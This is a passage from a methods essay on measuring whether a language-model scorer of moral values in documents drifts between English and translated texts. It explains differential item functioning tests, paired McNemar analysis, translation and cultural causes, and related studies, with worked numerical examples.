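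In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to grade 30 Korean essays, 24 written by language models and six by students. The models' essays had higher totals on average because they earned more points for formal features and organization. But the students' essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing. The study shows that one group can lead on the total while trailing on several criteria. It is weak evidence about who writes better, because the sample is small and the graders agreed only weakly on creativity and phrasing.

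### DIF and a general offset

Differential item functioning (DIF) can affect a single criterion even when documents in different languages have equal value content. A general offset shifts all the criteria together, for example when a scorer is more likely to give a yes to any question about a text in language B. Subtracting a constant from the total can remove a shared shift on average, but it can't correct the relative scores of the criteria when only one has shifted.

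Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010) distinguish two forms of DIF in their review of methods for health questionnaires, *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*. Uniform DIF is the same size at every level of what the scale measures. For example, the odds of a yes on authority (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) might be twice as high in B for every kind of document. Non-uniform DIF changes with the level, so the odds might be higher in B for documents with little value content and lower for those with a lot. In the measurement invariance equation, uniform DIF is a difference in intercepts, and non-uniform DIF involves a difference in loadings.

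### Methods for separate groups

Psychometricians developed the standard methods for questionnaires that different people answer in each language. The equivalent here would be to score 400 English pages and 400 unrelated pages in language B. The two sets may differ in value content, so each method first has to match comparable documents.

**Mantel–Haenszel** groups documents by their total score, then compares the odds of a yes in the two languages within each group. It combines the groups into one odds ratio:

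odds ratio = sum of (yes in B × no in English ÷ n) ÷ sum of (no in B × yes in English ÷ n)

The sums run over the possible totals, and n is the number of documents with that total. Suppose 30 of 100 documents in B with a total of 2 pass the authority criterion, compared with 20 of 100 in English. For documents with a total of 3, the figures are 60 of 100 in B and 50 of 100 in English. The odds ratio is then about 1.6, where 1 would mean no DIF. The method doesn't require a model of how answers depend on value content, but it can miss non-uniform DIF because opposite differences at low and high totals cancel out.

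**Logistic regression** also matches on the total, but it can test for both forms of DIF:

log odds of a yes = b₀ + b₁ × total + b₂ × language + b₃ × language × total

Language is coded 0 for English and 1 for B. *No impact of Asian ethnicity on EORTC QLQ-C30 scores* uses the common procedure of fitting three versions of the model. The first contains only the total, the second adds the language term, and the third adds the interaction between language and total. If the second fits significantly better than the first, the criterion shows uniform DIF. If the third fits better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. For a criterion graded from, say, 0 to 3, ordinal logistic regression allows the same comparisons, using the odds of scoring at or below each grade.

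**Item response theory** (IRT) replaces the total with an estimate of the underlying value content, which it derives from the whole pattern of answers. A common version is:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (value content − difficulty)))

A criterion's difficulty is the level of value content at which the scorer marks it yes half the time, and its discrimination is how steeply the chance of a yes rises around that point. A criterion has uniform DIF if its difficulty is different in B, and non-uniform DIF if its discrimination is different.

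| Method | What it matches documents on | DIF it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Total score | Uniform | Opposite differences cancel out |
| Logistic regression | Total score | Both forms | A short rubric gives a rough total |
| IRT with anchors | Estimated value content | Both forms | Needs more data and a model that fits |

A hybrid method uses the IRT estimate instead of the total score in a logistic regression. Scott and colleagues report that its results have tended to be similar to those from the ordinary total score, so the total score is usually good enough.

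### Choosing anchors, and when the test becomes circular

All three methods use some criteria to judge the others. If authority scores are inflated in language B, the totals there rise too, so a B document with a total of 3 tends to have less value content than an English one with the same total. The other criteria then seem too strict in B, even if they behave the same in both languages. Scott and colleagues call this pseudo-DIF.

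With IRT, a shift in all the criteria still looks like a difference in content. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* that adding a constant c to the value content of every B document and subtracting loading × c from the DIF of every criterion leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

Testers resolve this by assuming that some criteria, called anchors, behave alike in both languages, and using them to put the documents on a common scale. One common way to find anchors is to test each criterion against all the others and keep those that differ least between languages. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that this method assumes upward and downward differences cancel out, and that it wrongly flags many criteria when they don't.

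Purification is a way to improve the matching. In the version that *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36* describes, the researcher removes the flagged items from the total and retests every item, repeating this until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Each flagged item still counts towards the total in its own test, which reduces bias.

Purification doesn't work when most of a rubric's criteria drift. Suppose the log odds of a yes rise by 1 in B for four of the criteria and stay the same for care. Because the four shift by the same amount, purification would probably keep them as anchors and wrongly conclude that care, the only stable criterion, has drifted down by 1.

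Chen and colleagues propose choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. With equal loadings, this finds the right answer if more than half of the criteria are free of DIF, so a five-criterion rubric can tolerate two criteria with DIF. Strobl and colleagues caution that nobody can check this majority assumption from the data. They find it more plausible for exams that experts have spent a long time preparing. Developers can't assume the same about a new value rubric they have checked only in English.

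### What document pairs change

If the document pairs are well translated, the unknown constant c is zero, and the tester can measure every criterion's drift directly, even if all five drift. Anchors are then needed only to separate the drift a criterion shares with the others from the drift specific to it.

Each document is also matched with its own version in the other language, so documents don't need to be grouped by total score. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, where only one version passes a criterion, because pairs in which both versions pass or both fail don't show a direction of drift.

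To see why, suppose a document's log odds of passing are u in English and u + δ in B. If the errors in the two scorings are independent, then:

P(passes only in B) ÷ P(passes only in English) = e^u × e^δ ÷ e^u = e^δ

The document's own level, u, cancels out, so a sermon on kindness and a manual for fraud give the same expected ratio if they have the same drift δ. The number of documents that pass only in B, divided by the number that pass only in English, estimates this odds ratio. This estimate is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio with each pair as a separate group of two. If δ varies between documents, the estimate only summarises their different drifts.

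*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test that compares each text with an edited version of itself. GPT-4o scored 5,875 English school essays before and after the researchers inserted spelling errors, Spanish nouns, similar-looking Spanish words or phrases that mixed the two languages. It also scored the originals a second time to measure how much scores change without edits.

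Among the lowest-scoring quarter of the essays, increases and decreases in score partly cancelled out in the average. After the researchers replaced 40% of the eligible words with similar-looking Spanish ones, one essay rose from 15 to 60 out of 100, while another fell from 45 to 0. GPT-4o gave only an overall score, so the results can't show which part of its judgement changed. With a value rubric, a tester can check each criterion separately.

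### The 400 pairs, criterion by criterion

In the example with 400 document pairs, the total score was 0.35 higher in B. 200 of the English versions (50%) and 288 of the B versions (72%) passed the authority criterion. Both versions passed in 188 pairs, only the B version in 100, only the English version in 12, and neither in 100.

McNemar's test checks whether the two kinds of discordant pair are equally common:

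chi-square = (only in B − only in English)² ÷ (only in B + only in English)

For authority this is 88² ÷ 112, or 69.1. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Criterion | Pass only in B | Pass only in English | Odds ratio | McNemar chi-square | Points added to the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for legitimate authority | 100 | 12 | 8.3 | 69.1 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 0.04 |
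| Care for others | 28 | 16 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Fairness | 28 | 16 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| Restraint in using power | 28 | 16 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 0.03 |

The last column is the difference between the two counts, divided by 400. Authority accounts for 0.22 of the 0.35-point offset (63%), although it is only one of five criteria.

Ignoring the pairing gives an odds ratio of (288 ÷ 112) ÷ (200 ÷ 200), or 2.6. This is the change in odds for the whole sample, including documents that clearly pass or clearly fail in both languages. The paired ratio of 8.3 is the change in odds for an individual document, assuming constant drift.

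#### Comparing authority with the other criteria

The other four criteria also lean towards B. Together they have 114 cases that pass only in B and 62 that pass only in English, a ratio of 1.84. If we use them as anchors, authority's drift is an odds ratio of about 4.5 (8.3 ÷ 1.84). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.3 to 8.9 if we treat all the discordant cases as independent.

The cases aren't quite independent, because one document can appear under several criteria. The variances of the differences on the five criteria add up to 0.67, but the variance of the difference in totals is 0.81. The extra 0.14 means a document that gains a point on one criterion in B is slightly more likely to gain one on another. A bootstrap accounts for this. The tester draws 400 documents at random with replacement, keeps all ten answers for each, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this a few thousand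 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the confidence interval.

Honesty has a significant chi-square of 5.8, so it does drift, but comparing it with the anchors gives no good evidence that it drifts more than they do. The anchors (care, fairness and restraint) have a combined ratio of 1.75. Honesty's ratio of 2.1 is only 1.2 times that, with an interval of about 0.6 to 2.5.

Without the pairs, the same shifts could mislead a tester. Scott and colleagues explain that when logistic regression matches documents on the total, the criteria's log odds ratios sum to roughly zero. Subtracting the average from the five log odds ratios in the table approximates this effect. Authority's odds ratio would fall to about 3.3, and those of care, fairness and restraint to about 0.7. The tester would conclude that the scorer is stricter on these three criteria in B, although it passes more documents on each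 of them there.

#### Drift in both directions

The tester should also compare the number of discordant pairs with the number produced by rerunning the scorer on the same text. In the example, the difference between the totals from two runs on the English originals had a standard deviation of 0.50, as we'd expect if each criterion changed its answer for 20 of the 400 documents, ten in each direction, and the changes were independent.

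Care has 44 discordant pairs between English and B, more than twice the 20 between reruns. Its net shift is only 12 documents, so McNemar's test isn't significant, but changing the language still seems to alter the scorer's answer in both directions. A report should therefore give both counts for each criterion along with the ratio.

### Modelling both versions together

Factor analysis, the standard tool for testing measurement invariance, can check loadings as well as average drift. The ordinary multi-group version is wrong for document pairs because it assumes that the English and B texts come from separate samples, so it would treat 400 pairs as 800 unrelated documents. According to *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, researchers use multi-group analysis to compare different people, and often use a single-group model for repeated answers from the same people.

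With the standard deviations in the example and samples of 400, treating the paired scores as independent would raise the standard error of the difference in average totals from the correct 0.045 to 0.085. A real offset of 0.12 would then be only 1.4 standard errors from zero instead of 2.7, so the ordinary method for independent samples could easily miss it.

A repeated-measures model uses one row per document, with five answers for the English version and five for the B version. It has two factors that can correlate, one for value content as scored in English and one for value content as scored in B. It also allows the errors for the same criterion to correlate across versions, because an ambiguous anecdote that makes the scorer give the fairness point in English will probably have the same effect when translated into B, whatever the rest of the document contains. *Validation of the German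 Emotional Contagion Scale* used correlated errors this way for people who answered the same questions on four occasions.

The tester then adds the usual constraints, making first the loadings and then the intercepts equal in the two languages. With yes/no answers, the intercept is replaced by a threshold, the point on an unobserved continuous scale at which the answer changes from no to yes. *Factor structure and longitudinal measurement invariance of the K6* applies a repeated-measures model to skewed answers on a five-point scale, treating the answers as categories.

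Models for studies of people usually let the average level differ between two surveys, because a person's distress can change between them. With document pairs, the tester can instead fix the two averages to be equal, so that all the drift appears in the thresholds. If the model lets the averages differ, the shared drift moves into that difference, and the tester again needs anchors to identify what remains.

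A mixed logistic regression is simpler and answers most of the same questions:

log odds of a yes = document + document-by-criterion + criterion + language + criterion × language

The document term captures how readily a document passes criteria in general. The document-by-criterion term captures anything that affects the same criterion in both versions, such as the anecdote. The criterion-by-language interaction shows how far each criterion departs from the shared drift.

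Zeman, Giesinger and colleagues (2025), in *The EORTC QLQ-F17 as a shortened version of the EORTC QLQ-C30*, studied 2,672 cancer patients who each completed a full and a shortened questionnaire, in balanced order. They tested for differential item functioning (DIF) using only the first questionnaire each patient completed, so that the groups were independent. They used mixed models to compare each patient's repeated answers across the two questionnaires.

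The study also used its first seven questions as a benchmark. They were in the same position in both questionnaires, so the researchers treated any differences on them as random error. A tester of value scores could similarly add a few factual questions to the rubric for the test, such as whether the document mentions money. If the scorer also answers yes to these more often in B, the shared drift isn't limited to questions about values.

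### Correcting for many tests

With five criteria, 30 languages, and a test for each form of DIF, a developer would run 300 tests. At the 5% level, about 15 would be significant by chance even if nothing drifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that satisfies:

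p-value ≤ rank ÷ number of tests × 0.05

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest p-value that is at or below the cut-off for its rank, then flags that result and all those with smaller p-values. In the five McNemar tests, authority's p-value is far below both the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs. Honesty's p-value of 0.016 is above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.01 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off of 0.02 for the second-smallest p-value. Care, fairness and restraint each have a p-value of 0.07 and fail both.

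Researchers disagree about how large statistically significant differential item functioning (DIF) has to be before it matters. Scott and colleagues describe one rule that flags odds ratios above 2 or below 0.5. Two other rules use the extra variation in answers that group membership explains, but the threshold for large DIF is 0.26 in one and 0.07 in the other. For a filter, the number of points each criterion adds to the offset is a more useful measure.

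How much one criterion can distort the total score depends on the length of the scale. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* tested 35 questions about physical ability on 3,601 people. It repeated the analysis in 272 ways to see whether analytic choices affected the result. Four questions consistently showed differential item functioning between languages, but the effect on overall scores was negligible. In a rubric with five criteria, each one is a fifth of the total, so a single criterion that behaves differently by language can distort the score much more.

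### Limits of a five-criterion rubric

Short rubrics also make the standard tests weaker. A total based on five yes/no answers has only six possible values, and the two extremes provide no evidence of DIF because documents in every language have either passed all the criteria or failed them all. Purification shortens the total further, since removing two criteria leaves only three. Strobl and colleagues used four anchor items for some of the methods in their simulations, which in a five-criterion rubric would mean every criterion except the one under test.

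Paired tests avoid the problems with the total, but they can still miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose readers have sorted the 400 pairs into halves with low and high value content. In the low half, 60 documents pass the authority criterion only in B and 4 pass only in English, a ratio of 15. In the high half, the counts are 40 and 8, a ratio of 5. The ratios differ threefold, but the difference isn't significant (p is about 0.09) because so few documents pass only in English. The tester would need more pairs to tell whether the drift depends on value content.

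### DIF in translated benchmarks

The closest large test of DIF on language-model data uses exam questions instead of value criteria. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) analyses the answers of about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models answered 250 maths problems in 11 languages from the MGSM benchmark, and 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, which covers subjects from business to medicine. Both benchmarks consist of English questions and their translations.

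The researchers fitted IRT models to each language separately and measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W. W is 1 if the questions have the same order in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. On MGSM, W was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination in the IRT model that estimates both. Noisy estimates don't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers split the language models into two random halves, discrimination values from the two halves correlated at 0.61 within a language, while the average correlation between languages was only 0.10.

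For the DIF test, they chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. On MGSM that gave 63 anchors, which they used to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one. They then tested the other 187 questions for a remaining shift in difficulty and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions showed DIF against English, ranging from 34% to 63% by language, with Swahili and Telugu the highest. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, but Swahili raised it considerably, at 69%, while the other five languages ranged from 21% to 27%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

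These percentages leave out the anchors. If none of the MGSM anchors had DIF, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 36%. The researchers also chose the anchors using the same answers as the test, so some anchors may look stable by chance. The alignment would also remove any shift that the anchors share.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages than questions in the humanities and social sciences. Their agreement statistics support this, but their DIF results don't fit it well. STEM had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas, 45%, and humanities had the lowest, 24%. They don't reconcile the two findings, so a developer shouldn't infer from the paper that concrete, factual criteria will drift less than moral ones.

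The study tested only difficulty for DIF, because discrimination was too unstable for the researchers to find suitable anchors. This is a reason to check a value scorer's loadings directly, since stable difficulties don't guarantee stable loadings.

### From exam questions to rubric criteria

The benchmark study treated questions as the items and models as the test takers, whereas a value-score test treats criteria as the items and documents as the test takers. A mistranslated maths problem can change every model's answer, which looks like DIF. If the rubric stays in English, a mistranslated document affects only one of the 400 pairs. Translation errors can then produce DIF only if they recur, as they might if a translator made commands more deferential throughout the sample. The rates of 48.3% and 31.8% therefore can't be used to estimate how many value criteria will drift.

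The two studies also need anchors for different reasons. A model may really be worse at maths in Swahili, and Dhar and colleagues used anchors to separate that difference from changes in individual questions. Document pairs rule out a real difference between languages, so even a drift shared by all the criteria counts as an error in the scorer.

The criteria in a value rubric may have less in common than the problems in a maths test. A document can show great care for others and no respect for authority, and a developer may want the total to count separate virtues instead of measuring a single quality. Standard DIF methods assume a single quality, so matching documents on the total would make little sense for such a rubric. McNemar's test would still work, because it compares each document's answer on a criterion only with the answer for its translation.

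## Finding the cause of a shift

In the example with 400 document pairs, the scorer gave a pass on respect for legitimate authority to 50% of the English versions and 72% of the language B versions. Three things could cause that gap, and each needs a different fix.

**The translation changed the text.** The translator may have turned "she asked him to wait" into something closer to "she instructed him to wait". If this happened often, the B versions really express more respect for authority. The tester should then repair the pairs and leave the scorer unchanged.

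**The scorer works differently in each language.** Both versions may express the same respect for authority, but the scorer wrongly counts ordinary polite forms in B as deference. The developer then has to change the scorer or correct its scores.

**The words have a different moral meaning for readers of B.** A story about a son who turns down a job because his father objects might read as praise of duty in one country and as a sad story about control in another. Neither the translator nor the scorer has made a mistake here, and the developer has to decide which readers' interpretation the rubric should follow.

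| Cause | Observation that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text | Bilingual readers find a difference in meaning, and a more accurate translation reduces the drift | Repair the pairs |
| Scorer | People answer the criterion alike for both versions, but the scorer doesn't | Change the scorer or correct its scores |
| Readers | Bilingual readers call the translation faithful, but English readers and B readers answer the criterion differently | Specify in the rubric whose reading counts |

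More than one cause can affect the same criterion, so a tester usually needs several checks.

### A second translator

The simplest check is to have another person or system translate the same documents. If the drift in the total falls from 0.35 to 0.05, most of it came from the first translator's wording.

If the drift stays at 0.35, the translation could still be the cause, because two translators can make the same change. The National Academies describe an international assessment in which one country's translators simplified the language of a mathematics test by a grade level, which made the questions easier. A second team with the same aim would probably have done the same. Language models trained on similar text may also translate in similar ways, such as by using polite wording more often. Where B's grammar requires a choice that English leaves open, every translator has to add something.

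Measuring the tone of translations with software leaves the same ambiguity as a value score, because a difference could come from the translations or from software that rates some languages differently. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Linguistically Compare Test Translations* (2026) found large differences in the estimated emotional tone and sentiment of 13 translations of two psychological questionnaires, and either cause could explain them.

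### Round-trip translation

In a round trip, one translator translates the English text into language B, and another translates the result back into English without seeing the original. The tester then compares the two English texts. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used this check on its test scenarios and found a close match in almost every language. Zulu had noticeably less word overlap, although the similarity in meaning stayed fairly high. The lower overlap could reflect harmless rephrasing or lost detail.

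Translating a document into B and back can hide the change the tester is looking for. Suppose the translator adds deferential verb endings in B. The return translation drops them because English has no equivalent, so the final text matches the original. The check can also raise a false alarm if the only mistake is in the return translation.

Round trips are also useful for detecting a translated-text effect, because they produce a translated and an untranslated text in the same language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between human-written answers and machine versions made by round trip. They used 200 examples in each of 30 languages and showed each pair in both orders. Their measure is the share of consistent choices that favoured the machine version:

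bias severity = machine version chosen in both orders ÷ same version chosen in both orders

GPT-4o's bias was more severe in low-resource languages. The judge also tended to prefer machine text that was easier to predict from its English translation, which suggests one way a translated-text effect could arise.

However, a judge with no preference would score 0.5 on this measure, not 0. The paper's tables give averages of 0.03 to 0.42 for the judges the researchers trained, so those judges chose the human version more often. This weakens the paper's claim that the bias is a systematic preference for machine translation. The exercises also come from Belebele, whose non-English versions are human translations, so this part of the study compares two kinds of translated text. The study is a good reason to check value scores for a translated-text effect, but it doesn't show which direction the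 effect would take.

### Blind scoring by bilingual readers

A tester can check whether the scorer caused the shift by asking bilingual people to score the documents with the rubric. These raters shouldn't know which version is the original or what scores the scorer gave. Different people should read the two versions of each document, since someone who has just scored the English version will remember that score.

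Suppose these readers pass 50% of the English versions and 52% of the B versions on the authority criterion. The scorer's figures were 50% and 72%, so the scorer is the likely cause. If the readers pass 50% and 70%, their results nearly match the scorer's, and the cause is either the text or its readers. Comparing the versions side by side can then show whether the translator added anything. With 100 documents in each language, a gap of 20 points is about three standard errors, so a modest panel can detect drift this large.

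Bilingual readers may not represent the wider public. Someone who has lived in both communities may apply English-speaking norms to a B text, which would hide a real difference between audiences. People can also judge a moral question differently in their second language, so the panel should include native speakers of each language. Blinding can also fail, because readers may guess that a B document about baseball and school boards is a translation.

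Testers can instead compare readers who know only English with readers who know only B, but the two groups may differ in how they answer questions in general. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* had this problem when comparing health professionals in California, urban France and urban China. The questions reflected the same broad structure in each country, but the survey failed the stricter tests of invariance. The researchers suggest this may be because people understood the wording differently, because some answered on paper and others online, or because the pressure to give acceptable answers varied, but they could not tell which. The factual questions suggested earlier for the scorer would help here too, by showing whether B readers are more likely to say yes whatever the question.

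### Reading the documents with the largest drift

Reading the pairs whose scores changed most is a good way to get ideas about the cause. A reader might notice that many of them contain orders from parents, or that the translator dropped the irony from several. But these pairs were selected for their large changes, so they aren't typical, and some are there by chance.

In the example, the differences between versions had a variance of 0.81, of which 0.25 was noise, so about 69% of the variance would recur if the scorer ran again. A document that drifted 2 points more than average would be expected to drift only about 1.4 points more than average in a new run. The tester should rescore the extreme pairs before anyone reads them, and mix them with pairs that hardly drifted. If readers who don't know which pairs drifted most find added deference equally often in both groups, the added deference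 doesn't explain the drift.

#### What translators found in a Hebrew and Russian test

Test developers have used expert reading in this way for decades. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) studied Israel's university entrance test, which was written in Hebrew and translated into Russian. It found DIF between Hebrew and Russian speakers in 34% of the verbal questions. DIF appeared in 65% of the analogies, mostly favouring Russian speakers, and in 45% of the sentence completions.

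A panel of translators then suggested reasons for each flagged question. The main ones were that translation had changed a word's difficulty or the question's format or content, or that the subject was more relevant to one culture. A more literal translation wouldn't remove that last cause, because it is a difference between readers rather than in the text.

Experts can find a plausible reason for almost any result once they know about it, so a stronger test is to revise the question to remove the suspected cause and see whether DIF falls. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) describes such a test. A panel revised 37 of the flagged questions according to the suggested reasons, and new examinees answered them. DIF fell in 27 questions (significantly in 12) and rose in eight (significantly in two). Some of the fall may be chance, because the panel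 revised only questions that had already shown DIF. Still, the result suggests that the panel had identified many of the real causes, and the eight questions where DIF rose show why a tester should check an explanation before accepting it.

The same experiment is easy to run with a value scorer. If deferential verb endings seem to cause the drift on authority, the tester can replace them with plain ones in 100 of the B documents, change nothing else, and score the documents again. If the extra passes disappear, the endings caused them. Bilingual readers still have to judge whether the endings were translation errors or normal writing that the scorer scored incorrectly.

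The entrance test also suggests which documents to check first. In *translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests*, an interview on the site of the test-translation company cApStAn, Allalouf says that questions with less text tend to show more DIF because every word matters more. Scores for short posts and slogans may therefore shift more between languages than scores for long essays. Literary texts are also worth checking, since a web filter has to score stories and satire. *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of reading assessments* reports that an early international reading test relied mainly on expository prose, partly because nuances of style seemed hard to translate.

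### Separating language from translation

If all the originals are in English, every B text is also a translation, so the crossed design adds documents originally written in B. Let L be the language effect, which is how much higher the scorer scores a text in B than in English. Let T be the translated-text effect, which is how much higher it scores any translation than an original.

| Where the document comes from | Score in English | Score in B |
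|---|---|---|
| English original | content | content + L + T |
| B original | content + T | content + L |

Drift is the B score minus the English score in each row, so the content cancels:

drift for English originals = L + T

drift for B originals = L − T

Adding the two equations and halving gives L, and subtracting them and halving gives T. If the drift is 0.35 for English originals and 0.15 for B originals:

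L = (0.35 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.25

T = (0.35 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.10

With 400 pairs in each direction and a standard deviation of 0.90 for both sets of differences, the standard error of each estimate is 0.032, so the 95% interval for L is about 0.19 to 0.31. The interval from English originals alone was 0.26 to 0.44, clearly above the margin of 0.20. The language effect by itself might be just inside the margin, which matters because the scores of native documents on the web include L but not T.

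Existing studies tend to have only half of this design. Zhou, Resck and colleagues compared chatbot answers in 23 languages, but every non-English text was a translation from English, so the shifts they found are L + T. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* checked its judge, Gemma 3 27B, in the opposite direction by having it score models' responses in their original language and in English translation, which measures L − T. The two sets of scores had similar distributions except for small differences in Zulu. This is reassuring, but L and T could have cancelled out.

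#### Assumptions behind the two equations

The equations assume that the effects are additive, so a text gains L for its language and T for being a translation, whatever its content. They also assume that T is the same in both directions. If translation into B adds T_B and translation into English adds T_E, then:

drift for English originals = L + T_B

drift for B originals = L − T_E

Now there are three unknowns and only two equations. The same drifts of 0.35 and 0.15 fit L = 0.25 with T = 0.10 in both directions, but they also fit L = 0.15 with T_B = 0.20 and T_E = 0. They also fit L = 0, with translation into B raising scores by 0.35 and translation into English lowering them by 0.15. Deferential verb endings could produce this last pattern, since translators add them when translating into B and lose them when translating into English. Someone using the crossed design would then mistake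 a change made by translators for a language effect.

Documents first written in a third language can help. Once translators have put them into both English and B, their drift is L + T_B − T_E, so:

L = drift for English originals + drift for B originals − drift for third-language originals

If the third drift is 0.25, L is 0.25 and the translation effects are equal. If it is 0.35, L is only 0.15. This works only if T_B and T_E don't depend on the language of the original. The estimate is also noisier, and matching the precision of the two-way design takes about six times as many pairs in each set.

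The language effect may also differ between the two sets of originals because native documents contain more local content. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of questions that need culture-specific knowledge in tests from the Nordic and Baltic countries. It ranged from 14.3% in a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams to 97.8% in a quiz on Swedish people and events, compared with 27.8% in Global MMLU. If there were no translated-text effect, but L were 0.35 for English originals and 0.15 for B originals because the scorer treats local content differently, the tester would see the same two drifts and wrongly conclude that T is 0.10.

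Labelling documents for local content and comparing similar ones reduces this risk. Thellmann and colleagues had three native speakers label 100 questions in each of five languages. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. GPT-5.2 matched the majority label 90.6% of the time, so a model could label a large sample. However, GPT-5.2's mistakes more often overstated than understated how culture-specific a question was.

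Even a perfect estimate of L doesn't show whether the scorer or the readers caused it. If B readers really see more respect for authority in the same words, L includes that difference.

### Do moral questions mean the same to readers everywhere?

The best-studied evidence on readers comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much they care about the five moral foundations used to label Skórski's posts. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) review its problems in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. An earlier test of the 20-question version in 27 countries found that it lacked the invariance needed to compare scores between countries. Another study found that Iranians and Americans answered in different patterns, so their raw scores weren't comparable either.

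*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reaches a more favourable conclusion using data from 30 societies. It found the same five foundations in Western and non-Western cultures, but the questions' loadings differed. This supports configural invariance but not metric invariance. The two studies disagree about whether the five-part structure holds everywhere, but neither supports comparing average scores between countries.

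Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire using data from 25 populations, and they report that it performs well across cultures. They split fairness into equality, which favours equal shares, and proportionality, which favours rewards that match effort or merit. This split matters for the fairness criterion in the example rubric, which is whether a document favours judging people by the same standards. An article that defends paying the best workers more could pass if fairness means proportionality and fail if it means equality, and readers in different places may differ on which meaning they use.

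These questionnaires measure what people endorse, but a value score measures what a document expresses. Someone who cares little about authority can still recognise that a sermon praises obedience. The results therefore make it plausible that readers will sometimes disagree about a faithful translation, but they don't show how often.

### Do models adopt the values of a language's speakers?

Some drift might be useful if a scorer's answers changed with the language because it had learned how each community judges. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked for this in models that judge moral dilemmas. The current version of the study covers 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It uses translations of two English benchmarks and one Chinese benchmark, plus UniMoral, which includes judgments of dilemmas by speakers of each language.

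On both English benchmarks, the models agreed best with human judgements in English. On the Chinese benchmark they did best in Russian, with an F1 score of 0.51, so the paper's statement that English scores highest there too is wrong. On UniMoral, F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Since nobody had translated UniMoral's dilemmas, the researchers conclude that translation isn't the main reason for the differences.

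That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Different people supplied the judgements in each language, and they may have agreed with one another less in some languages. The Hindi score of 0.32 is also oddly low. If each dilemma offers two actions, guessing would give about 0.5, so the low score might partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

The researchers also checked whether the models' choices on UniMoral followed the moral values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. Care had no significant link with the choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the five moral foundations did. One model's explanations relied mostly on weighing consequences in all six languages except Hindi, where they put more emphasis on duty. The researchers consider this broadly consistent with earlier work on South Asian values.

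Farid and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that a model reading Hindi judges text as Hindi speakers would, although the study didn't test document scoring and a missing correlation can come from noisy data. A developer who wants to defend a shift in scores as cultural sensitivity needs to show that the shift matches the judgements of actual readers.

### Is drift always an error?

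Zhou, Resck and colleagues treat any change in score between faithful translations as bias. This assumption is built into their analysis, because their formula gives each answer a content term that is the same in every language. The assumption is useful in practice because a developer can't excuse a faulty scorer by calling its errors cultural. It also suits a rubric about what a document says, since an essay that condemns bribery still condemns it when translated into Korean.

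The opposing view is that moral content depends partly on the audience. Atari and colleagues cite research in India in which Brahmins considered it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A memoir that cheerfully mentions such a haircut would seem harmless to most American readers, but those Brahmins would think its author was making light of a moral violation. Farid and colleagues want training and evaluation to connect language and cultural context to moral values. Skórski's explanation of the authority gap in Polish also assumes that a community's way of speaking can change what counts as an expression of authority.

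The disagreement is partly about what the score should measure, and more data can't settle that. A rubric has to state whose reading counts.

| Standard in the rubric | Should a faithful translation keep its score? | What to compare the scorer with |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed definition for all languages | Yes | Trained readers who apply the definition |
| The document's original audience | Yes, because the audience stays the same | Readers from the original community |
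| Whoever reads this version | Not always | Separate groups of readers for each language |

A score can correctly change with the language only under the last standard, so accepting that morality depends on an audience doesn't by itself justify different scores. For example, if a rubric scores the memoir by how its original Brahmin readers would see it, the score should be the same in Hindi and English.

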